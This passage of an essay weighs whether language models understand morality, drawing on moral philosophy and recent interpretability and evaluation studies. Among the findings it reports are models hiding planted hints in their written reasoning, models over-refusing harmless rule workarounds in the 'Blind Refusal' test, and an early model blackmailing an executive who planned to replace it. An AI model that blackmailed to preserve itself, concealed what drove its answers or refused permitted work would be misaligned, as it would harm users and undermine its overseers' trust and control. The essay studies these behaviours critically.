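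It is also debatable whether a method that unifies many facts amounts to understanding them. An ordinary clock adds hours by rotation, much as the network does. If you turn the hour hand from 12 to 9 and then on by five hours, it points to 2, and nobody thinks the clock understands why. Someone who learns a method from a teacher can understand it as well as the person who discovered it, so it matters less that the network found its method while a clockmaker designed the clock. It matters more that a child who understands clock arithmetic, unlike either device, can see that days of the week work the same way and can explain to her brother why 14:00 is two o'clock.

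Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding why something is so, because its method relies on true principles, unifies many facts and extends to new ones. That may be too generous, since the network can only add. The finding is more useful as evidence against the view that a network trained to predict answers can only memorise them or pick up superficial associations. Searle would still count the circles as syntax rather than understanding.

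### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Most people can't inspect a model's internal activity, so they have only its written reasoning to go on. Researchers test whether that reasoning is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by biasing questions, for example by suggesting that an expert favoured one answer (described in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). The bias swayed the models, but their explanations didn't mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two early reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

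Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with hints towards a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, the rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer.

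These rates depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its 2025 result, and Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the admission. The gap may also arise because answers are short and seldom list everything that influenced them.

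Written reasoning can also come too late to affect the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares what a probe can read from a model's internal activity with what another model can infer from the text written so far. On MMLU, a broad exam with relatively easy questions, the probe could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start, well before the other model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions this gap almost disappeared, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was still working out the answer as it wrote. This fits what Pan and colleagues report about depth. A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take before it writes something down. Within that limit it can take steps without writing them, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in getting from Dallas to Austin.

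Models may also choose actions before they write any reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, such as a search engine, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model towards the opposite choice changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

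A probe that seems to reveal a model's decision may only reveal what the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a small reasoning model working through multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later reject, a probe picked out that option 79% of the time and the eventual answer only 30%. One of the experiment's control checks failed, partly because models tend to go through the options in order, so the result is tentative. The steering experiment is harder to explain by what the model was about to mention, but even there the model may have had only an early leaning that its reasoning could still have overturned.

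Some written reasoning does affect what models do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that two small models made choices closer to their own moral judgements when asked to think about what was at stake before acting. An unrelated writing task of the same length had less effect.

A model's written moral argument, however good, may therefore not be what produced its verdict. Suppose the woman whose father has dementia mentions that her brother, a professor of ethics, thinks their father should go into a care home. A model might agree because of that remark and then write four paragraphs about her father's safety. Even if the paragraphs were excellent and she could check every claim in them, she couldn't learn from them what the model would have advised if her brother had opposed the move. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the high-principled language in models'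 moral explanations, which may be a surface effect of post-training.

People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. A manager who rejects an applicant because of her accent may sincerely believe he was worried about a gap in her CV. We don't conclude that he never reasons, though we might trust his explanations less. With a model, the woman can at least ask again in a new conversation and leave out her brother's opinion.

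### Moral concepts inside models

Most studies of moral concepts inside models use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes adds liberty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the first five in 14 open models. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and defined its direction as the model's average activity on those scenarios minus its average activity on the other scenarios. They then checked whether each direction picked out the Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation.

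The directions did this to some extent for all five foundations in all seven models that had only been through pretraining. The separation was sometimes weak, but it shows that models can pick up distinct moral concepts just from predicting text, as Zhu and Lazar suggested. Post-training then changed the directions in different ways. For instance, it made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

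Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily with the strength of the steering. So the directions can influence what models write about morality. But a model could rate statements about loyalty more highly without understanding that loyalty to a friend doesn't require hiding his crime.

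In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether small pretrained models have just one general detector for moral content, which would be a poor basis for judgement. The test measured the angles between the directions for six moral foundations. The cosine of the angle is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It averaged 0.26 in one model, against 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts. The six directions are therefore distinct but have something in common, which could be their moral content or, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, just their emotional charge. Each probe was trained on only 64 examples.

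Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions for care and authority explained only part of the direction for dilemmas of this kind, and Reblitz-Richardson interprets the rest as the conflict itself. But the probes only had to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so that remainder might also reflect something else the dilemmas shared, such as dramatic wording.

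*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) comes closer to examining reasoning, because it follows models through a moral problem. GPT-5 and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, worked through 1,200 scenarios in four written steps. Another model divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories, including Kant's ethics of duty and utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and stayed the same throughout in only about one chain of reasoning in six. The reasoning was less erratic than this sounds, because the leading theory often got only about 35 points, so a small change of emphasis could put another one ahead.

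Probes could partly recover the mix of theories from the open models' activity, with 17% to 22% less error than a baseline that used only the step number. They worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, but Huang and colleagues estimated that steering would reduce switching between theories most at other layers. Without steering, chains of reasoning that stuck to one theory were slightly more accurate in both models. Steering the models as they wrote increased this advantage in Qwen and removed it in Llama, but the comparison is uncertain because the steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones.

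The probes also measured the model's activity at the end of each step, after it had written the words that earned the points. So they may have detected only that the model had just written about duty, which doesn't show that duty influenced its verdict.

None of these three studies traces a morally relevant fact through to a judgement, as researchers traced a model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In the case of Wei, who told his friend's family about her marriage, the fact might be that she had asked him to. Researchers would have to find where a model represents her request, remove only that, and see whether the model starts to treat Wei as if he had betrayed her. If its advice stayed the same, the request probably wasn't the reason it had judged that he hadn't betrayed her, even if it had cited the request.

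## What moral understanding is, and how language models compare

If removing the woman's request changed a model's advice, researchers would know that its judgement depended on the right fact, but they might still wonder whether the model understood why that fact mattered. Philosophers have argued for years about what such understanding is, mostly with people in mind, and they often use the example of a woman called Eleanor.

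The philosopher Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) recounts the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has lately noticed that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor seems to know that eating meat is wrong, but she would have to ask her friend again to find out whether eating sardines is wrong too.

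The example comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Moral testimony is someone's word on a moral question, and Hills argues that it can give Eleanor knowledge but will not usually give her understanding. Hearing the reason as well doesn't help much. In another version, which Sliwa discusses in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), a friend, Mary, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor can now repeat the reason, but she still can't tell whether it applies to animals kept in better conditions, or to fish. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, mentions a non-moral example of the same gap, a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't explain how.

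On Hills's account, to understand why an act is wrong you must judge correctly that it is wrong and why, and be able, in suitable circumstances, to do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain this in your own words;
3. conclude that it is wrong from the reasons that make it so;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case in which the reasons differ a little;
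5. find the right explanation when you know only that the act is wrong;
6. find the right explanation in the similar case too.

Hills thinks each ability is necessary and suspects that together they are enough. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she compares moral understanding to know-how, which people develop by practice and can't easily get from being told. She accepts that children and some adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement may rely on moral testimony.

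Nothing on the list mentions feelings or a body, so a machine could in principle have all six abilities. The requirement to judge is harder to check, since a sceptic can always say that a model produces the sentence "that was wrong" without judging anything.

### Understanding as a large amount of knowledge

Sliwa thinks the only difference between Mary and Eleanor is that Mary knows more. Mary has read about how farmers keep and slaughter animals. She knows that the stalls may be filthy, that the animals may lose their young, and which of these things actually happen. Eleanor knows only that the animals suffer somehow. Sliwa measures knowledge by the possibilities a person can recognise and rule out. If a doctor and a layperson hear that a friend died of small cell lung cancer, both can rule out a car crash, but only the doctor can rule out other kinds of lung cancer, because the layperson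 has never heard of them.

On Sliwa's view, you understand why an act is wrong if you know enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. Someone might claim over dinner to understand why smoking causes cancer, but not at a conference of lung specialists. If Sliwa is right, there may be no single answer to whether a model understands why factory farming is cruel. A model has a great deal of information about it compared with Eleanor, but may be missing something compared with someone who has worked in a slaughterhouse for a year.

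Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether moral understanding can depend on luck. Hills imagines a school that has received a batch of wildly inaccurate history books. By chance you get the only accurate one, read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and conclude that he was evil. Hills says you understand why he was evil but don't know why he was, because you could so easily have had another book. Sliwa answers that a good ability can produce a true belief by accident. A woman who mistakes an apple-shaped box for an apple may be right that there is an apple in front of her, because there happens to be one inside the box, but she hasn't seen it. Language models learn from both accurate and inaccurate books. On Hills's view, a model that reasons well from a fact it was lucky to pick up can still understand, while Sliwa's view also requires it to have a reliable way of getting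 its facts.

Sliwa also objects that Hills's list makes understanding too much a matter of argument. She describes Julie, who is honest and kind and responds to what matters in every situation, but who, when asked for reasons, shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa credits Julie with deep moral understanding. She also cites George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. When the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows, Orwell saw for the first time, without reasoning his way to it, how wrong it was to cut short a healthy life. So Sliwa defines the capacity for moral understanding as the ability to acquire moral knowledge, whether by reasoning, perception, imagination or feeling.

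Julie does the right thing but can't explain it. Language models are nearly the reverse, since they explain very well but people wonder whether the explanations come from understanding. Sliwa says that skill in giving moral explanations can be excellent evidence of understanding, but is not the understanding itself. This skill is weaker evidence in a model, because producing good explanations is close to what developers train models to do.

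### Kant's shopkeepers

People can understand why an act is right and still do it for some other reason. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. He thought only the first act had moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right, so Hills says his act has no moral worth either.

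Other philosophers give more credit to someone who relies on moral testimony. Julia Markovits argues that a patient has a good reason to take a medicine when her doctor advises it, and that someone who follows moral advice can be in the same position. Hills replies that the expertise belongs to the doctor. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that testimony can pass on moral reasons and that people can then act for those reasons. Hills accepts that it can pass on knowledge of the reasons but denies the rest. Sliwa (2016) requires only that someone cares about doing right and knows that the act is right, and people who rely on testimony can meet both conditions.

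A right answer reached for the wrong reason deserves some credit, because the self-interested shopkeeper's customers do get the right change. But self-interest gives him no reason to be honest with a tourist who can't count the coins and will never come back, so his reasons should matter even to customers who don't care about his character.

A model could be in a similar position. Developers reward it for answers that people like, so it might recommend honesty because raters approve of honest advice, and recommend something else where raters prefer flattery. This is a real danger, but rewarding a model doesn't show that it has happened. A boy whose parents gave him sweets for telling the truth may grow up to tell it when there are no sweets. Lazar would like experiments to address, among other questions, whether language models act for the right reasons.

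### A lift to the hospital

Ruth promises to drive her neighbour Sam to a hospital appointment. The night before, a friend invites her to the coast. She goes, and texts Sam an apology from the car. He can't find a taxi in time, and the next appointment is two months away. Ruth acted wrongly because Sam was counting on her and she had told him he could.

Now suppose Sam rings on Wednesday afternoon to say his sister will take him, so Ruth doesn't need to. Ruth goes to the coast. She hasn't done what she promised, but she has done nothing wrong, because Sam released her.

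In a third version, Sam's sister takes him to his appointment, but he forgets to tell Ruth, who goes to the coast and sends the same late text. Ruth's trip does him no harm, but she has still treated him badly, since for all she knew he was still waiting for her. A simple rule against breaking promises gives the wrong answer when Sam releases Ruth from her promise, and a rule based only on harm gives the wrong answer here.

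A current model can follow an explanation of the original case. If Sam complains that he was counting on Ruth, it can fill in what he left unsaid, such as that he would have booked a taxi if she hadn't offered. A sceptic may object that models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, and that a model that accepts every explanation isn't following any of them. Lazar had a more encouraging experience in late 2025. He wanted help finding posts by people trying to get round unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, flatly refused. Claude was reluctant but explained why, and agreed to help when he addressed its concerns. Someone would have to try Claude with a reply that didn't address its concerns to find out whether it was following his explanation or just giving in.

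Models are very good at explaining things in their own words, and for that reason this ability impresses sceptics least. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* sorted the explanations of 13 models by stages of moral development, a scale psychologists devised for people that runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. All 13 models gave mostly explanations from the top two stages, roughly the reverse of the human pattern. Some gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. The paper suggests that models are engaged in "moral ventriloquism". A defender can answer that grand language doesn't make an explanation false, and that judges also write more grandly than they talk. The mismatch between reasons and choices is harder to defend in the models that show it.

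A model given only the facts about Ruth will also conclude that she did wrong. But many stories resemble hers, so it might recognise the type of story and give the usual verdict without using the reasons. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested something closer to what Hills has in mind. They asked twelve leading models to apply a moral principle by identifying what matters in a situation and laying out the steps from premises to verdict. Some scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the required output format and the framing of the task. People also lose marks in exams for these reasons, though someone with a firm grasp of a principle should be able to apply it under more than one set of instructions.

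The fourth ability, applying the reasons to similar cases, is the one Eleanor most obviously lacks. A good current model should easily handle the three versions of Ruth's story. A sceptic will say this is because people have often written about releasing someone from a promise, and will point out that models in early 2025 could define a concept perfectly and then misapply it.

Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali got less favourable results when they tested how models treat rules. In their *Blind Refusal* experiment, users ask for help getting round a rule that is unjust, illegitimate or absurd, or that plainly deserves an exception, and helping would harm nobody. In the control cases, a model would be right to refuse. Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, and that Grok would help with most requests, including many obviously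 harmful ones. Claude and Gemini told the cases apart better, though they also refused too often.

A model that defends an absurd rule as firmly as a sensible one looks a lot like Eleanor with her sardines. But Lazar thinks models do this because post-training makes them side with authority, not because they can't see when a rule has lost its point. If he's right, the GPT models are like a clerk who knows a rule is silly and enforces it anyway. Refusal rates can't show whether a model knows the rule is silly. It would help to ask the models what they think of the rule without asking them to break it.

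The last two abilities involve giving the right reason for a verdict. Suppose someone tells a model that Ruth acted wrongly in the version where Sam forgot to ring. Sam didn't miss his appointment, so the model has to explain the verdict by Ruth's willingness to leave him stranded. Current models are good at finding explanations like this, but a sceptic may object that they also find them for mistaken verdicts. If someone insists that Ruth did wrong even though Sam released her, a model might give a reason for that too, perhaps that she should have checked whether he meant it. Hills requires the right explanation, and there isn't one here, because Ruth did nothing wrong. A defender can point out that people also invent reasons for verdicts they are given. Rejecting the verdict and pointing to Sam's phone call would be a better sign that the model understands.

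### "It only learned from what people told it"

Some sceptics argue that a model can't understand morality because, like Eleanor, it has only ever taken other people's word for things:

1. A model gets all its moral beliefs from human testimony.
2. Testimony can't give anyone moral understanding.
3. Therefore a model has no moral understanding.

One reply is that children also learn from testimony and come to understand, but it isn't clear how much of their morality they learn this way. Li notes in a dissertation that many psychologists think direct testimony has little influence on children's morality, and give more weight to children's own abilities and intuitions. Rottman (2017) points out that earlier experiments had shown testimony affecting children's moral behaviour, but not how they acquire moral beliefs. Children don't believe only what their parents tell them. Hussar and Harris,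 in *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, studied six- to ten-year-olds who had become vegetarians in families that ate meat.

A better objection is that words can teach in more than one way. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. A boy can take his grandmother's word that gloating is wrong, or he can work it out for himself after she asks how he felt when his cousin gloated about beating him at cards. Books and websites contain plenty of both kinds of teaching, so a model that learned from them need not have learned as Eleanor did.

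A sceptic might doubt that a model can work anything out from what it reads. Sliwa quotes the philosopher Stephen Grimm, who says he could accept every step of a proof on someone's word and still not see how the theorem follows. Accepting more claims this way wouldn't necessarily help. Sliwa replies that after weeks of conversations with Mary, Eleanor could learn enough to understand. The small network that learned clock arithmetic offers some support for this, since it learned a general method from only sums and their answers.

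A model also can't believe everything it reads, because people contradict one another. Sliwa imagines Sara, who has poor moral judgement but defers to reliable advisers. Sliwa argues that Sara needs some moral competence of her own to choose them well, because she must be able to recognise kindness and good sense. A model may need something similar to separate good advice from bad, although developers and raters do part of the choosing for it.

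What a model reads may still be a poor substitute for experience. Sliwa compares learning to recognise unfairness to learning to read X-rays, which takes practice on a lot of them. A model's training data contains far more cases of unfairness than any person has met, but mostly in descriptions by people who had already decided what was worth mentioning. The model is like a trainee who has read a million radiologists' reports but seen few X-rays. Similarly, Lazar says of tests of moral reasoning that anyone who has summarised a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. The argument from testimony therefore gives some grounds for thinking that models may be worse at spotting moral reasons in real situations than in written descriptions, though it doesn't show that they can't understand those reasons.

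### "It can argue for any side"

A model can defend Ruth's trip to the coast or condemn her for it with equal fluency, depending on what it is asked to do. Some people conclude that it has no view of its own. But when a barrister can argue for either party, or a good teacher can make the best case for a position she rejects, we usually take this as a sign that they understand the issue well.

The difference is that the barrister has her own opinion outside court. If a friend asks what she really thinks of Ruth, she will give much the same answer on any day and to any friend. It is less clear that a model would. Yu and colleagues cite work from 2022 on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Freire and colleagues report a related worry from the paper on moral competence that Haas led, which is that models can answer from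 several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of their own.

The 2022 finding is about much older models, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* describes nearly the opposite fault in recent ones, an almost robotic consistency across dilemmas. Both findings could be true, because the consistency is in the stage of moral reasoning that a model's explanations show. A model could appeal to a high principle every time but choose a different one depending on who is asking.

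Someone could check this with Ruth's story by having a model write her defence and then asking it, without assigning a side, whether she did wrong. If its own defence persuades it, the model isn't much like the barrister. The defence itself is also informative. If Ruth simply abandoned Sam, an honest defence has to look for excuses, such as how rarely she gets a day off, but if Sam released her, it only has to mention the phone call. A model that writes the defences this way is responding to the difference between an excuse and a reason, even though it is arguing on request.

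## Whether moral understanding needs feeling, consciousness or accountability

Suppose a model has all six abilities on Hills's list. It can explain why Ruth shouldn't have gone to the coast and why Sam's phone call would have made the trip all right. Some philosophers would still deny that it understands, perhaps because it has never felt let down, it isn't conscious, or nobody can hold it to account for its verdict. People often raise these objections together, but they don't always apply together. A dog has feelings but doesn't have to answer for a broken vase as a guest would. Accountability can also exist without feeling, since a company has to answer for its debts even though only its staff feel anything.

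### Judging without feeling

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement comes from feeling. David Hume thought we naturally share the pleasures and pains of people close to us, and so come to approve of traits that tend to please people and disapprove of those that hurt them. Because we feel more for friends than for strangers, he wanted us to correct our feelings by taking a "general point of view". Rationalists in the tradition of Kant give reason the main role. As Fitzpatrick (2026) explains in *Animal Normativity*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that the essence of morality is judging what we ought to do and acting on that judgement. This means stepping back from our motives and asking whether we should have them.

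A sentimentalist can argue as follows:

1. Judging that an act is wrong involves disapproving of it, and disapproval is a feeling.
2. Nobody understands why an act is wrong without being able to judge that it is wrong.
3. Language models have no feelings.
4. Therefore they don't understand why any act is wrong.

A rationalist will object to the claim that moral judgement involves feeling by describing a being that has never felt anything but sees through bad excuses and gets the right answer in cases that puzzle the rest of us. It would be odd to say that this being has never made a moral judgement just because it has no feelings. A sentimentalist can't reply by citing their theory, since the example challenges that theory, but the rationalist can't simply assume that the being's verdicts are real judgements either.

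A language model is also a poor example of such a being, because it learned from people who do feel. A colour-blind man can learn from the labels which paints are red, but this doesn't show that people could have come up with the word "red" without seeing colours. Hume could likewise say that a model's condemnation of Ruth doesn't show that people could have come up with moral words without feeling.

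Psychopaths may be a better test, because they can often tell what other people feel without sharing the feeling. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy (representing someone's state of mind) from affective empathy (feeling some of it oneself). On her account, psychopaths have plenty of the cognitive kind and little of the affective kind, while autistic people are the other way round. She concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Jeanette Kennett had argued that empathy can't be necessary, because in her view autistic people lack it but can deliberate and judge morally. The two philosophers disagree partly because Kennett doesn't divide empathy as Aaltola does.

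Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, mentions two other readings of psychopathy. Psychopaths may know that an act is wrong and not care, which would make them bad moral agents, but still moral agents. Or their trouble with morality may come from a more general weakness in governing themselves by reasons. For example, someone who can't stick to a plan for his own benefit will probably be bad at keeping promises too.

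If a psychopath knows that fraud is wrong but feels nothing about it, that is a problem for sentimentalism. Sentimentalists can reply that when he calls fraud wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. It is hard to see how he could prove them mistaken without starting to care. Psychopaths are also an imperfect guide to AI models, because they get bored and angry and want things that other people have. A being with no feelings at all might have no such wants, and so less reason to hurt anyone.

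### Eating the dog

Sentimentalists also cite moral dumbfounding, in which people condemn a harmless but taboo act, such as a family eating their pet dog after it has died, and stick to this verdict even after admitting that they can't give a reason for it. Some philosophers and psychologists concluded that feelings, not reasons, produce such verdicts. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) defends an explanation based on reasons. Possible reasons include doubting that nobody was harmed, or thinking that the family owed the dog something better.

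*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes a test of this kind on GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, models from 2024 and 2025. In one part, the models' verdicts on harmless taboo acts resembled people's but were slightly more lenient, and the models were less inclined to prevent the acts. As with people, how wrong they rated an act depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful they rated it.

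In the other part of *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 acted as an agent, carrying out requests as well as judging them. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but frequently helped users carry them out. In a control scenario where the user was openly malicious, it always refused. Helping with an act it condemned isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a librarian might disapprove of eating a dead dog and still find the owner a recipe because the choice is the owner's.

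The ratings are awkward for sentimentalists, because if a system without feelings produces the pattern they took as a sign of feeling, the pattern is a poor sign. Sentimentalists can reply that the models copied the pattern from people whose feelings produced it, much as the colour-blind man copies the labels. That may well be true, but then the ratings are not evidence about whether a model needs feelings of its own to make a judgement.

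### Emotions inside a model

Both sides have so far assumed that models have no feelings, but there is now some evidence that models have internal states that work a little like feelings. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They then used the model's internal activity on these stories to find a direction for each emotion, much as Yu and colleagues did for each moral foundation.

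The directions respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" direction became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, though only the number had changed. Sofroniew and colleagues also had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, ranging from being trusted with something important to someone to helping to defraud elderly people, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had started equally attractive, the model would choose one about 77% of the time after "blissful" was added to it, and about 15% of the time after "hostile" was added.

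The directions also affect moral conduct. In one test, the model worked as a company's email assistant and learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs on scenarios like this, though the released version rarely does. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72% and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

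None of this shows that the model felt desperate, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it did. The directions mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including a story character's, and don't amount to a lasting mood. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* also describes emotion directions that change behaviour in a model with only 124 million parameters, which few people would credit with feelings. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compare the findings with what emotions do in living things and ask what it would take for a model's states to serve the same functions.

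Models' reports about their feelings are even weaker evidence. *Crocodile Tears*, a study described by Harvard's Ash Center, found that leading models report feeling conflicted about hard trade-offs and then make sweeping, decisive choices. People who feel torn also have to choose, but one would expect the conflict to show in some of their choices.

A sentimentalist who cares only about what feelings do could accept that models have something like feelings, and the argument that models can't judge morally would then lose its support. But moral understanding requires more than a state that influences verdicts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering models towards disgust made them condemn acts more severely, although they still condemned acts more strongly when they judged them more harmful. An act doesn't become worse because the judge feels disgusted, so this effect looks more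 like bias than moral insight.

The "angry" direction is a better candidate for Hume's disapproval. Anthropic found that it became active when a user asked for help optimising engagement among young, lower-income users who tended to spend a lot, which is a suitable object for anger. To fill the role Hume gave disapproval, though, the direction would have to help produce the model's verdict, not just accompany it.

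A model can also treat people's emotions as evidence without having any itself. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models judge an act more harshly if the person describing it expresses anger or disgust. It attributes this to what the emotions suggest, which is that somebody did something wrong. It explains the effect of relief similarly, since a relieved person was probably expecting trouble. A detective could reason like this about a suspect without sharing the suspect's relief.

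### Moral zombies

Many people will say that a state isn't a feeling at all unless someone is conscious of it. Searle came to think that understanding of any kind requires consciousness, and Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued this for moral understanding in particular. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically just like a person and behaves like one, but has no experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that give to charity, betray their friends and protect the weak, all without any empathy or guilt. She thinks they wouldn't be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them. Her argument runs roughly like this:

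1. Only a being that values something can act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. Therefore algorithms can't act for moral reasons.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says that the woman's struggle is an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no idea how aching arms feel and no desire to relieve them. Véliz doesn't think sympathy requires having felt the same kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other pains, but the robot has felt none.

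In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it. That part of her case is out of date, because users now give models reasons every day and the models often change their answers. But this wouldn't change her mind about the main point, because a zombie would change its answers too.

Semler replies by imagining a robot with everything a moral agent needs except consciousness, and argues that it would still be a moral agent. It could have desires, because a desire needn't come with a feeling. A teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on the board may not feel any longing for it. The robot could also know, without feeling pain itself, what causes pain, that those who have it want it to stop, and how it changes what they do. People rely on knowledge like this when they think about animals. We believe it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although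 we can't imagine what it is like to be one.

Véliz could answer that we know what it is like to hurt and can extend this knowledge to the octopus. Semler doubts that understanding depends so much on extending our own experience. Someone who has only been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression, while someone who has never been betrayed can know enough about disloyalty to avoid it. But Semler accepts that everyone in these examples is conscious. There is no known case of moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such understanding is possible remains partly speculative.

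The argument that moral understanding requires consciousness seems strongest when the moral reason is pain itself. Suppose you learn that some distant creatures have a state called "vrill", which they avoid and will give up other things to be rid of. You could become very good at preventing vrill and still wonder whether there was anything bad about it, since even a thermostat can be said to avoid the cold. We don't wonder this about pain, because we know how it feels. A being that had never felt anything might have to take our word that pain is bad, as Eleanor takes her friend's word about meat.

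Other moral reasons depend less on experience. In the version of Ruth's story where Sam forgot to ring, nobody suffered, but Ruth still treated him badly, because as far as she knew he was waiting for her. A being without consciousness could work this out from what she had promised and what she believed, though it might still need someone to tell it why being left waiting is bad.

### What reasons do, and what a bus should do

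Semler is a functionalist about moral agency, holding that it depends on how reasons govern what a being does. A moral agent must notice the relevant facts, treat them as reasons for or against an act, and act differently if those reasons change. If it is dividing money between two people and learns that one has stolen from the other, it should reconsider the split. A zombie, a being that behaves as we do but has no conscious experience, could do all of this. It could also hurt someone, explain why that was wrong and offer compensation. Semler doesn't claim that any existing AI system has the necessary abilities, and thinks that simple chatbots don't.

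One of Véliz's two answers to functionalists is that algorithms can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, and would then need an exception for vaccinating children, then more exceptions. This is a good objection to hand-written rules. But a language model can answer that the vaccination is fine without a programmer having thought of the case, so the objection needs other support when applied to such models.

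She also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. That risk is a reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence about what an algorithm understands. More than one party can also be at fault, as when a manager tells a clerk to cheat customers and the clerk does it.

Matthew Brophy's functionalism in *Black Box Deployed* (2025) is more modest. He assumes that language models have no moral agency or real understanding, and he leaves responsibility aside. He asks what behavior a system should demonstrate before anyone gives it work with moral consequences, such as driving a public bus. He proposes ten criteria: moral concordance, context sensitivity, normative integrity, metaethical awareness, systemic resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination.

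In Brophy's criteria, moral concordance means behaving in line with widely accepted principles. Metaethical awareness includes recognising when reasonable people disagree, and systemic resilience means continuing to behave well when someone tries to trick the system. Suppose the bus leaves its route to take a collapsed passenger to hospital. Under these criteria, it should be able to give the other passengers a sensible explanation, and it should stay on its route if a passenger is only asleep.

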